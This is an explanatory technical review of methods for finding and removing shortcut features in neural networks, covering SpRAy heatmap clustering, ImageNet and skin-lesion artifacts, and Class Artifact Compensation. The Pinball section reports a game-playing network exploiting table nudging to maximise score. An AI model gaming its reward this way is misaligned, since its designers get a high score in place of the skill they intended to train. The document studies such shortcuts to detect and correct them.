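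Noise is an unusual input that might lower the score of any class, so the reverse test, on pictures without aeroplanes, is more informative. Padding these pictures with a suitable uniform colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which need it at the sides. This fits how people photograph planes, since a camera pointing upwards usually leaves out the ground and buildings.

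The experiments show that padding influenced the score, but not how many predictions depended on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not rely mainly on the border. They also warn that the network might report aeroplanes whenever a camera points at an empty sky, but they did not test this.

Together, a cluster, its heatmaps and an edit that changes the output are good evidence that a model uses a strategy, but they cannot show that it uses no others. The researchers had missed the padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy revealed it but may have missed other shortcuts, and there is no complete list of the shortcuts in a natural photo collection to check against. The analysis also cannot reveal how a model would respond to a feature that appears in none of the images it is run on.

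### Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied neural networks that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error, with the game score as the reward. In Video Pinball, the network scored better than humans, but its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. Replays showed that the network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, often enough to steer it but never so often that the game declared a tilt and penalised the player. It sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then bounced it through another passage at the top left for as long as possible.

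A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong pushes, but the video game allows nudging, and nudging maximises the score. Whether it counts as a shortcut therefore depends on whether the goal is a high score or skill at pinball.

People found this exploit by reading heatmaps and watching the game, before any clustering. Lapuschkin and colleagues then applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play. The Pinball heatmaps formed three main groups, one for attempts to reach the right-hand passage and two for play on the left, with the ball either high or low. In Breakout, where the player breaks a wall of bricks with a ball, one group covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the final stage, when the network had dug a tunnel through the wall and kept the ball above it.

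Clustering the recorded frames directly gave many small clusters, mostly of moments close together in time. Clustering the heatmaps gave fewer, clearer groups because the heatmaps left out parts of the screen that did not matter for the network's next move. The phases were already known, so this result is a test of the method on one recording per game and not a new finding.

Relevance maps could also track how a strategy developed. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks on Breakout and measured the relevance of objects in the game at 200 stages of training. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and then the tunnel through the bricks after roughly 50 stages. In a smaller network, the tunnel never gained much relevance, and the network's play remained below human level.

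### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

Schramowski and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to scientific data they had collected themselves. They cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots, and placed them on agar, a nutrient gel. They then photographed the discs with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. The dataset had 504 samples from healthy plants and 1,906 from infected ones, and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

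A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, while a second network trained on ordinary colour versions reached 89%. The researchers found the near-perfect result suspicious because the task is difficult, so they computed heatmaps, using Grad-CAM instead of LRP. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late layer by how strongly the output responds to it, then adds the weighted maps into one coarse map.

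Before clustering, they applied a Fourier transform to the maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had suggested for future work. They chose it because it better separated strategies they had already noticed in single samples, so here too the clustering organised an earlier finding. The clustering gave two strategies for the hyperspectral network, one per predicted class. The network used large areas of the leaf for healthy samples and the agar for infected ones, even when the infected leaf had visible spots. Measurements showed that the agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

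To correct the networks, a plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. Schramowski and colleagues then trained the networks again from the same starting point, with an additional penalty:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n} \sum_{d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}} \sum_{k} c_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here h_nd is the activation of unit d in the last convolutional layer for picture n, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The weights c_k compensate for the unequal class sizes. A_nd is 1 in the background and 0 on the leaf, so the penalty grows when a change in the background would change the prediction. The factor λ₁ sets the penalty's strength, and Schramowski and colleagues chose it by looking at the resulting heatmaps.

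After the correction, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots. This alone is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the penalty and the heatmaps both depend on gradients in the same layer, and the researchers had tuned the penalty until the heatmaps looked right. An independent test needs pictures in which the agar gives no clue. None existed, so Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of every test picture with a constant value.

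| Test pictures for the hyperspectral network | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average of all backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole pictures | 50% | 82% |

The drop from 99% to 95% might reflect a successful correction, because relying on the agar still helps a network classify the original test pictures. The uncorrected network still had 81% accuracy when every picture had the same average background, so it must also have learned something from the leaf. With the other replacement value, its accuracy fell to chance level. The corrected network was more accurate in both cases and much less sensitive to the choice of value, but neither artificial background shows how it would perform on leaves in a field.

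The same approach gave less clear results in the five-class horse experiment. When Schramowski and colleagues penalised reliance on the tag, the heatmaps no longer highlighted it, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The horse class still contained the tag, so accuracy may have fallen because the model lost the shortcut, useful skill, or both.

The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 on the network trained on colour images, but none made it ignore the background entirely. After correction, its accuracy was 87%, and it still based some decisions on the agar. The researchers attribute the difference between this network and the corrected hyperspectral one to the data, because the hyperspectral network judged the leaf mainly by wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images do not contain.

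## Searching ImageNet, face and skin-lesion models for artifacts (2019–2022)

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could look at the eigenvalues and t-SNE plot of each one. ImageNet's 2012 edition (ILSVRC2012) has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training pictures. At five minutes per class, looking through the plots would take more than 80 hours, and would have to be repeated for every new model. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019) therefore added a score that ranks the classes, so that a person can start with the most suspicious ones. This preprint was the first version of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

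The preprint examines VGG-16, a publicly available 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each class, the researchers computed LRP maps of the roughly 1,300 training pictures. They always computed the map for the correct label, so the map of a misclassified picture still shows the evidence for its true class.

### Changes to the clustering

All the maps were 224 × 224 pixels, so Anders and colleagues skipped the shrinking step and compared all 50,176 scores. They linked each map to its 10 nearest neighbours, although the logarithmic rule from the earlier work gives 8 for a class of this size. With fewer neighbours the graph broke into too many pieces, and using more than 10 made little or no difference.

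One-sided links, which had full weight in the earlier work, now had a weight of 0.5, while mutual links kept a weight of 1. An unusual map that is not among any other map's neighbours is therefore more weakly connected to the rest.

Computing all the eigenvectors of a class would be slow, so the researchers computed only 32 with the iterative Lanczos algorithm. For a class of n pictures, this reduces the number of steps from the order of n³ to the order of 32n², which is about 40 times fewer when n is 1,300.

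The researchers also tried to make the comparison less dependent on where the relevance falls. They replaced the original method's Euclidean distance, which compares two maps position by position, with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This treats each map as a set of points and compares the distances between points within one map with those within the other. Moving, rotating or mirroring a pattern leaves these distances unchanged. For the points, the researchers took each map's strongest pixels in order until they had 99% of the map's total relevance.

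With this distance, SpRAy grouped pictures of great grey owls by the face and head shape, and pictures of ring-neck snakes by the head and brightly coloured neck, which are sensible features to base a prediction on. However, these groups were much harder to interpret than those from the Euclidean distance, where the maps in a group light up in the same place and a person can see at once what they share. The researchers returned to the Euclidean distance for the rest of the study, so the ImageNet artifacts below were found by comparing maps position by position.

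### A score for each class

The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, an old statistical technique that finds the direction along which known groups of points differ most. Here each point x is one picture, described by its 32 coordinates in the eigenvector table, and the groups are clusters C_1 to C_m from k-means. Write μ_c for the mean of cluster c and μ for the mean of all the points. Two matrices describe the spread within and between the clusters:

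$$S_w = \sum_{c=1}^{m} \sum_{x \in C_c} (x - \mu_c)(x - \mu_c)^{\top}, \qquad S_b = \sum_{c=1}^{m} (\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^{\top}$$

For any direction v, the ratio of the two spreads measures how well that direction separates the clusters. The best direction gives the separability of the clustering:

$$J_m = \max_{v} \frac{v^{\top} S_b\, v}{v^{\top} S_w\, v}$$

J_m depends on the number of clusters m, which nobody wants to choose by hand for 1,000 classes. Anders and colleagues therefore ran k-means with every m from 2 to 30 and took the mean of the 29 results:

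$$\tau = \frac{1}{29} \sum_{m=2}^{30} J_m$$

Suppose a class has 100 pictures, each described by a single coordinate, with 90 around 0 and 10 around 1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall mean is 0.1. The between-cluster spread is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, the within-cluster spread is 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the ratio is 0.82. If both groups are three times as wide, the within-cluster spread rises to 9 and the ratio falls to 0.09. If the groups instead have 50 pictures each and the original standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 0.5.

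The small, tight group scores higher than the even split because S_b counts every cluster once, regardless of its size. This suits the search for artifacts, which often affect few pictures. S_w is a sum over all the pictures, so the score tends to be lower for larger classes. That matters little in ImageNet, where the classes are of similar size, but it would complicate comparing a class of 100 pictures with one of 10,000.

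| Highest scores | τ | Lowest scores | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 | Sliding door | 0.41 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 | Bannister | 0.42 |
| Book jacket | 1.14 | Pencil sharpener | 0.43 |
| Bottle cap | 1.13 | Thresher | 0.43 |
| Tennis ball | 1.13 | Wallet | 0.43 |
| Clumber (a spaniel) | 1.12 | Home theater | 0.44 |
| Stole | 1.06 | Fountain | 0.44 |

The laptop class stands far above the other classes because it contains computer-generated laptops in an identical pose. In the sliding-door class, the researchers could not identify a clearly separate strategy.

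The other 986 classes must have scores between 0.44 and 1.06. Several of them contained artifacts, including garbage truck, jigsaw puzzle and mountain bike, so inspecting only the seven highest-scoring classes would have missed these. The score ranks classes for inspection but gives no clear cutoff. Like the clustering it is based on, it also misses shortcuts that the network uses on nearly every picture of a class.

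### Planted colours, and why backdoor detectors are a poor substitute

Nobody has a full list of ImageNet's artifacts, so Anders and colleagues also worked with artifacts they planted themselves. In MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, they changed the colour of a fifth of the digits in a class. Unlike a tag or a border, a colour is not confined to a particular group of pixels. They report that the extended SpRAy could confirm artifacts planted in such toy settings.

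An experiment with the same digits shows why the search has to involve the model as well as the data. The researchers trained a simple network many times, each time with a fifth of one digit class coloured. Every network reached about 99% accuracy on a test set with the same share of coloured digits, only about 0.02% better than on a test set without colour. When the researchers coloured every digit in the test set, some networks were hardly affected, while others fell to 10%, the accuracy of a network that gives the same answer for every picture. All the networks had the same design and were trained with the same share of coloured digits, so a method that inspects only the pictures could not identify which ones had learned to rely heavily on colour.

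Detectors for planted backdoors are an alternative, since they also look for a small group of odd pictures within a class. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed one such detector, Spectral Signatures, in 2018. It takes the hidden-layer activations for all pictures with a given label, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and flags the pictures furthest out along it.

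Whether this works depends on how far the odd pictures lie from the others. If a share p of the pictures is shifted by a distance s, the shift adds p(1 − p)s² to the variance along its direction. Suppose that 10% of the pictures are odd, and that the ordinary pictures have a variance of 1 along their widest direction and 0.5 along the direction of the shift. In a backdoor, the odd pictures show the wrong object for their label, so the shift may be large. If s = 6, the shift adds 3.24, its direction becomes the widest, and the detector finds the odd pictures.

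A natural artifact, such as the blue colour on correctly labelled zeros, is likely to cause a smaller shift. With s = 2, the shift adds only 0.36, for a total of 0.86. The widest direction is still the ordinary one, which might be the slant of the digit, so the detector flags the most slanted zeros. SpRAy depends less on distance, because maps in a tight group can have their nearest neighbours inside the group even when the group is not far from the rest. It also keeps 32 directions instead of one.

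### What the search found in ImageNet

After the ranking, the researchers inspected the clusters by eye and found the following artifacts, some of which were reported in the later version of the paper.

| Class | Artifact |
|---|---|
| Laptop | the lid of a computer-generated laptop, always in the same pose |
| Stole | white, digitally rounded picture corners; a wooden mannequin head |
| Garbage truck | a yellow watermark in the bottom left corner |
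| Stethoscope | padding at the top and bottom |
| Jigsaw puzzle | a puzzle pattern pasted over the picture, in at least three variants |
| Mountain bike | a grey border |
| Carton | faint Chinese characters in the centre; a small orange watermark at the bottom right |
| Ocarina | a coloured pattern |
| Swimming trunks | people's upper bodies |

Unlike the padding on the PASCAL VOC aeroplanes, which came from preprocessing, the stethoscope padding was already part of the picture files.

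A cluster with relevance on a watermark suggests a shortcut, and the researchers tested several suspected shortcuts by editing pictures. They first pasted the artifact onto pictures of other classes and measured whether the network's prediction shifted towards the artifact's class. They used 2,000 random pictures for each artifact except the mannequin head, which they had to place by hand on 10 pictures. They then painted over the artifact in 10 to 44 affected pictures of its own class. The changes in probability below are in percentage points.

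| Artifact | Change in rank after adding | Change in probability after adding | Change in probability after removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole, rounded corners | up 58 places | +0.04 | −18 |
| Stole, mannequin head | up 106 places | +0.8 | −37 |
| Jigsaw pattern 1 | up 221 places | +1.6 | −1.5 |
| Jigsaw pattern 2 | up 356 places | +84 | −92 |
| Jigsaw pattern 3 | up 356 places | +95 | −93 |
| Mountain bike, grey border | down 101 places | +0.01 | +2 |

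Two of the three jigsaw patterns dominate the prediction. The network classifies almost any image as "jigsaw puzzle" when one of them is pasted onto it, and it no longer recognises most of the pictures that had them once they are removed. In many of these pictures, the pattern may be the only thing that identifies the class, because it covers a photograph of something else, such as a panda or a pair of ladybirds. It is debatable whether the pattern is an artifact, since the label roughly describes a picture cut into puzzle pieces. But it is a shortcut, because the network has learned a few pixel-identical templates.

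The stole artifacts are weaker. Adding a mannequin head to an unrelated picture raises the probability of "stole" by less than one percentage point, but removing it from a picture of a stole lowers the probability by 37 points. The head evidently adds to other evidence for the class but is not enough alone. Anders and colleagues conclude that the network has backup strategies for this class, because the correct label dropped by less than one rank on average. However, a 37-point loss could still change the answer on a harder picture.

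The grey border failed both tests on average, although adding it to one picture of a moped changed the model's prediction to mountain bike. The researchers suggest that it failed because borders also appear in pictures from other classes, such as espresso maker and guillotine.

The later version of the paper adds a test with a VGG-16 fine-tuned on 100 of the classes without any correction. The researchers put each artifact on every validation picture. Accuracy collapsed with the jigsaw pattern and fell clearly with the Chinese characters, but changed little with the garbage-truck watermark, the rounded corners or the orange carton watermark. The orange watermark also occurs in many other classes, and it sits so close to the edge that random cropping during training may often have removed it. A distinct cluster with strong relevance on an artifact therefore does not imply that the artifact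 matters much for accuracy, so an audit needs the editing tests to tell the serious cases from the harmless ones.

Some artifacts also occur in ImageNet's official validation pictures. When the researchers clustered the jigsaw class's training and validation pictures together, the cluster with the pasted pattern included some from the validation set. The published accuracy for this class is therefore partly due to the shortcut.

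Heatmaps for two other networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, also highlighted the artifacts in the carton, garbage-truck, jigsaw and stole pictures that the researchers examined. DenseNet-121 has a rather different design, and its heatmaps followed textures and colours more than edges. The comparison covers only a few example pictures, but it suggests that the shared training data caused the problem.

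### Searching in hidden layers

People's upper bodies in the swimming-trunks class are a harder kind of artifact, because they vary in position, pose and size. In the later version, Anders and colleagues also clustered the relevance of hidden layers, whose units respond to patterns largely regardless of where they appear.

The score τ can also be used to compare layers. Simple artifacts, which always change the same pixels in the same way, separated best from the rest of the class in the input, while the upper bodies separated best in a deeper layer. This suggests running the analysis at several depths, since the complexity of an artifact is not known before it is found.

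Clustering cannot separate two features that always appear together in the pictures, whichever layer is used. All the stole pictures with rounded corners show the same person with the same blue stole, apparently from one photographer, so a cluster of them could reflect the corners, the person or the stole. The edits in the table above separate the corners from the other features, but only because someone already suspected the corners.

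### Plasters on skin and collars on faces

Anders and colleagues then turned to two smaller datasets with more serious uses. Earlier work had already reported problems in both, so these cases are weaker evidence than the ImageNet results that SpRAy can find new problems.

ISIC 2019 is a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions with their diagnoses. In the largest class, melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole), some pictures show a coloured plaster next to the lesion, which no other class has. The researchers trained a VGG-16 on 90% of the labelled pictures, and it reached 82.15% accuracy on the rest. Moles are benign, so a network that takes a plaster as evidence for a mole might classify a melanoma next to a plaster as harmless.

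Plasters differ in colour, shape and position, which makes it hard to paste a standard one onto other pictures. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier to tell pictures with plasters from pictures without them, using the activations of a hidden layer. The direction that separates the two sets is the concept activation vector (CAV), which they later used to remove the artifact. They then added this direction to the activations of every picture and observed the network's output.

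| Where they added the direction | Mean probability of the true class | Mean probability of "mole" |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original network) | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Input | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Layer 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

At layer 10 the direction pushes nearly every picture towards "mole", as a plaster shortcut would. At the input it only disrupts the network's predictions, which suggests that raw pixels are too complex for a single direction to represent a plaster. The original network's value of 0.97 looks better than its 82% accuracy because the test used the network's training pictures, as ISIC 2019 came without a labelled test set.

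This result shows that the direction encodes something specific to moles, which could be a property of the moles themselves. To identify it, the researchers computed LRP maps for the linear classifier. At layer 10, the relevance lay on the plasters, while the lesion had neutral or negative relevance. At layer 4, some of the relevance lay on the mole. Together, the two checks make a reasonable case that the network uses the plasters, but neither shows how it responds to a photograph of a melanoma next to a real plaster, which would be the dangerous case.

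The researchers trained a VGG-16 to predict gender on Adience, a set of face photographs, and it reached 94.02% accuracy. Shirt collars are common in the pictures of men and rare in those of women. They picked pictures of men with and without collars by hand to compute the collar direction. Adding this direction at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94.

The heatmaps were less convincing than those for the plasters. In pictures of men, the relevance lay mostly on collars but also on uncovered ears, another feature that an earlier study had found networks use to recognise men. In pictures of women, the linear classifier sometimes mistook the outline of long hair for a collar, and in one picture it mistook a pearl necklace for one. Its training pictures showed only men, so it had not learned to separate collars from other differences between the sexes. The same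 problem arises with any artifact that occurs almost only in one class, and it affects corrections as well as audits.

### Software for repeating the search

Research groups can run such an audit with three open-source packages that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) released in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence). Each package covers a stage of the work.

Zennit computes the relevance maps for networks written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks. Users can assign a different LRP rule to each type of layer. Zennit also temporarily restructures some networks, for example by merging a normalisation layer into the layer next to it, because many LRP rules are designed for a simpler structure. According to Anders and colleagues, the main alternative for PyTorch, Captum, offered only the basic rule with the stabilising ε.

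CoRelAy computes the distances between relevance maps, then the nearest-neighbour links, eigenvectors and clusters. It stores each intermediate result, so changing only the number of clusters does not require recomputing the eigenvectors. According to the software paper, SpRAy can usually run on a single computer for a dataset the size of ImageNet.

ViRelAy shows the results in a web browser, with the two-dimensional plot next to the eigenvalues, the cluster sizes and the pictures with their heatmaps. A user can save a selection of points or share it as a link. The link makes it easier for a second person, such as a dermatologist, to check whether a cluster reflects an artifact.

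The packages are still in use. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, PLOS ONE, January 2026) is a revised description of them and lists applications in tissue analysis and the study of how people walk. All three packages have reached version 1.0.0. *Zennit* is listed on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, as under active development but mostly stable.

The new version of CoRelAy also corrected a mistake that could affect older results. According to the release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of corelay*, the formula for graded links between maps had used the distance instead of the squared distance. With σ = 1, two maps at a distance of 3 should have a link of exp(−4.5), or about 0.01, but the old formula gave exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. This made the links between dissimilar maps too strong, which tends to blur the gap between clusters.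 Analyses that used nearest-neighbour links, such as the ImageNet study, do not depend on this formula.

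## Class Artifact Compensation: adding the artifact everywhere or projecting it out (2019–2022)

Once a person has decided that a feature is an artifact, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) keeps all the pictures and changes how the network uses them. A simpler remedy is to delete the pictures that contain the artifact and train the network again, but Anders and colleagues consider this naive because those pictures usually contain valid features too, such as a mole next to a plaster. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to pictures from every class so that it no longer predicts the label. The projective version, P-ClArC, removes the artifact from every picture.

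In principle, both versions could work on pixels. A person can copy a watermark from one picture onto others, but removing one is harder because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. Plasters and shirt collars vary too much to copy this way, so the correction for such artifacts acts on a hidden layer, where a single direction can represent the artifact in its various forms.

### The artifact as a direction

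At a hidden layer, each picture becomes a list of activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. To find the artifact's direction, Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the points of pictures with the artifact from those without it. The classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary with as wide a margin as possible on both sides. Its weight vector v, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is the concept activation vector (CAV). Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how strongly a network responds to a concept that people can name.

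When v is scaled to length 1, the dot product v·x is the position of a point x along v and the picture's artifact component.

Both sets of pictures should come from the same class. Plasters occur only next to moles in ISIC 2019, so if the set without plasters included every kind of skin lesion, the linear classifier could separate the sets partly by recognising moles. The direction v would then point partly towards "mole", and removing it would remove valid evidence. Delzer and Bender add that both sets must also be representative of the class. If people tended to put plasters next to small moles, for example, v would partly encode size.

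The drawback of this restriction is that a direction learned from one class may not fit the others, as when long hair was mistaken for a collar.

### One formula, two reference points

Both versions use the same formula:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^{\top})\,x + vv^{\top} z$$

Here I is the identity matrix and z is a reference point. The product vv^T x is the part of x that lies along v, so the first term removes this part and the second puts the corresponding part of z in its place. An equivalent way to write the formula is

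$$h(x) = x + (v \cdot z - v \cdot x)\, v$$

Every point moves along v until its artifact component equals that of z, and nothing changes at right angles to v.

In a two-unit layer with artifact direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation x = (5, 0) has an artifact component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. If the reference point z has v·z = 1, the correction moves x by −2 along v to (5, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6), which has an artifact component of 0.6 × 3.8 − 0.8 × 1.6 = 1. But if the first unit responds to a valid feature, such as the outline of a mole, the correction has also reduced that feature's activation from 5 to 3.8, because the first unit's direction is not orthogonal to v. With v = (0, 1), the correction would have left the first unit unchanged.

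The formula works only if v has length 1. If v had length 2, vv^T would be four times too large. A point 1 unit beyond the reference along v would end up 3 units on the other side of it, so the correction would amplify the artifact's variation. The sign of v does not matter, because v appears twice.

The two versions differ only in z, which is the mean of the clean samples in P-ClArC and the mean of the samples with the artifact in A-ClArC.

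### Why adding the artifact requires retraining

Suppose a network separates moles from melanomas with two hidden units. The first, x₁, responds to a valid feature and is 1 for moles and −1 for melanomas. The second, x₂, is 4 if the picture shows a plaster and 0 otherwise. Plasters appeared only next to moles in training, and the network learned the score x₁ + x₂, where a positive score means "mole". The network classifies every training picture correctly but mistakes a melanoma next to a plaster for a mole.

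The artifact's direction is v = (0, 1). The clean moles have an artifact component of 0 and the moles with plasters have a component of 4, so P-ClArC sets the second unit to 0 for every picture and A-ClArC sets it to 4.

| Picture | Activation | Original score | Score after P-ClArC | Score after A-ClArC, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mole with plaster | (1, 4) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
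| Melanoma | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Melanoma with plaster | (−1, 4) | 3 | −1 | 3 |

With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the network's decision boundary is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the ideal boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. P-ClArC moves every point to x₂ = 0, where the two lines cross, so the biased network classifies the points as an ideal one would. A-ClArC moves every point to x₂ = 4, where the slanted boundary is at x₁ = −4, to the left of all the points, so the network classifies them all as "mole".

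A-ClArC therefore continues training the layers above the correction while applying h to a random share of the pictures, whatever their class. The network now receives melanomas at (−1, 4) as well as (−1, 0). Changing b alone is not enough to classify all four kinds of picture, because with a score of x₁ + x₂ + b, the clean mole requires b > −1 and the melanoma with a plaster requires b < −3. Training has to lower the weight of the second unit.

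The layers below the correction stay frozen. Delzer and Bender explain that the network could otherwise learn to represent the artifact along a new direction, and v would no longer match it. The same applies to retraining a network after P-ClArC.

P-ClArC without retraining amounts to a small change in the next layer. If that layer computes w·x + b, the projection is equivalent to the new weights and bias

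$$w' = (I - vv^{\top})\,w, \qquad b' = b + (w \cdot v)(v \cdot z)$$

In the example, w = (1, 1) becomes (1, 0) and b stays 0, which is the ideal boundary.

The result depends on the network having learned to classify clean pictures correctly. If nearly all the moles had come with plasters in training, the network might have learned the score x₂ − 2 and ignored the valid feature. After the projection every picture would score −2, and the network would call them all melanomas. According to Delzer and Bender, whether P-ClArC needs retraining depends on the learned boundary, which in turn depends on how the artifact is distributed in the data. P-ClArC can correct predictions on pictures in which the artifact misled the network, such as the melanoma with a plaster in the table. Anders and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it does not improve generalisation because the weights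 never adapt. But P-ClArC cannot add a valid feature that the network has not learned.

### What the experiments measured

In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Anders and colleagues claim that ClArC can "un-Hans" models trained on datasets such as ImageNet. Ordinary test accuracy cannot confirm this, because it should fall slightly when a successful correction stops the model from using the artifact, but it would also fall if the correction merely damaged the network.

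The researchers therefore also tested the networks on pictures with the artifact added. In some experiments they added it to the pixels, and in others they mixed the direction v into the activations of a hidden layer.

| Experiment | Test pictures | How they added the artifact | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ClArC, coloured digits | MNIST test digits | Pixels | The same network before extra training |
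| A-ClArC, ImageNet, input | Validation pictures from 100 classes | Pixels | Same extra training without the artifact |
| A-ClArC, ImageNet, hidden layers | Validation pictures from 100 classes | Direction v | Same extra training without the artifact |
| P-ClArC, coloured digits | MNIST test digits | Pixels, and separately direction v | Uncorrected network |
| P-ClArC, ImageNet | Validation pictures from 100 classes | Direction v | Uncorrected network |
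| P-ClArC, ISIC 2019 | Training pictures | Direction v | Uncorrected network |
| P-ClArC, Adience | Held-out faces | Direction v | Uncorrected network |

For Adience, they also counted changed predictions on the faces. They corrected each ImageNet network for only one artifact, so the experiments did not produce a network free of all the artifacts the search had found.

### Results of adding the artifact

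For the coloured digits, Anders and colleagues trained the networks from the earlier experiment for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), now with a fifth of every class in the artifact's colour. Afterwards, all the networks did about as well on a fully coloured test set as on the realistic one, including those whose accuracy had fallen to 10%. This is strong evidence that the method works in a simple case, where the researchers knew the artifact exactly and could reproduce it in every picture. The retraining needed no CAV and is much the same as ordinary data augmentation.

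On ImageNet, they pasted the watermarks, patterns and other artifacts onto training pictures from 100 classes and fine-tuned a VGG-16 on them for ten epochs. They fine-tuned a comparison network for the same time on unaltered pictures, so any difference comes from the added artifacts and not from the extra training.

With the jigsaw pattern on every validation picture, the corrected network reached about 50%, far above the comparison network. The Chinese characters from the carton class harmed the corrected network clearly less than the comparison network, and the mannequin head harmed it slightly less. The correction brought little or no gain for artifacts that had hardly affected the comparison network.

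Heatmaps for sample images agreed with the accuracies. The corrected networks consistently put less relevance on the artifact than the original network did, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shifted relevance less predictably and, for the carton class, increased it on the characters.

The corrected networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures did not visibly decline, but this is weak evidence that accuracy held up for the class that contains the artifact. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so in a test with 100 classes, misclassifying every picture of one class would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

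Anders and colleagues then used CAVs instead of pasted pixels, at the input and at two hidden layers (4 and 10). They chose four artifacts of increasing complexity: the jigsaw pattern, the grey border on the mountain bikes, the coloured pattern on the ocarinas and the mannequin head. During fine-tuning, they applied the direction to each picture with 50% probability, mixing it equally with the original activations. The corrected networks did as well as the comparison networks on unaltered data, and far better for all four artifacts when the researchers added the direction to every validation picture.

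As in the search, the best layer depended on how complex the artifact was. The input worked best for the jigsaw pattern, and layer 10 worked best for the mannequin head. At the best layer, the corrected network was almost as accurate with the direction added as without it.

This test uses the same vector v for training and testing, so it shows only that a network has learned to ignore v, whatever v represents. The corrected ocarina network, for example, passed the accuracy test like the others, but its heatmap still had relevance on parts of the coloured pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern varied too much between pictures, or that their example pictures did not define it precisely enough.

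### Results of projecting the artifact out

The same weakness is more serious for P-ClArC, because the projection passes such a test by construction. For any number c,

$$h(x + c\,v) = h(x)$$

since the formula overwrites whatever component x has along v. This is true even if v has nothing to do with the artifact. The researchers' mixing procedure also halves the rest of the activation, so the original output does not return exactly, but the projection still removes all of the added direction. Anders and colleagues recognise the problem and say that the recovery alone is not sufficient evidence. They therefore also checked whether v stands for a feature of the right class and whether the heatmaps changed in the right places.

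The coloured digits provide an independent test because the researchers coloured test digits from every class. Networks corrected with P-ClArC were more accurate than uncorrected ones, and their advantage grew with the share of coloured digits. Their accuracy still fell somewhat as the share rose, and the results varied widely between colours. The researchers attribute this variation to directions learned from a single digit class, which may not fit the other classes.

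As a control, they projected out random directions, and accuracy dropped far below that of the uncorrected network. They conclude that the learned directions are meaningful. But the size of the drop is surprising, because a random vector of length 1 with thousands of entries is almost orthogonal to any particular feature, so removing it should change very little. The random vectors may have been longer than 1, or may have had only positive entries and so encoded something like overall brightness. The control is therefore weaker evidence that the learned directions are meaningful than the coloured pixels are.

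For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues divided each picture's output scores by the largest absolute value, then compared the scores for the true class and the artifact's class. The results for the mannequin-head direction at layer 4 were as follows:

| Setting | Mean score, true class | Mean score, "stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Direction added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Direction added, P-ClArC applied | 0.87 | 0.11 |

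The second row shows that the direction encodes something specific to stoles. The third row mostly follows from the algebra. On unaltered pictures, P-ClArC changed the mean scores by at most 0.03, so the side effects were small on average.

Judging by the heatmaps, P-ClArC corrected some artifacts better than others. It reduced the relevance of the laptop lid most cleanly at layer 4, and that of the mannequin head and the swimmers' upper bodies at layer 10. For the rounded corners, the correction looked right at layer 4, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole that always appears with them, while the corners gained some relevance. The linear classifier's heatmap had highlighted the corners at both layers, so projecting out a direction that seems to match the artifact can still produce the wrong correction.

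For the plasters in ISIC 2019, the researchers added the direction and then applied P-ClArC. Perfect recovery would have restored the original mean probabilities of 0.97 for the true class and 0.51 for "mole".

| Layer | True class, direction added | True class, then P-ClArC | "Mole", direction added | "Mole", then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
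| 10 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

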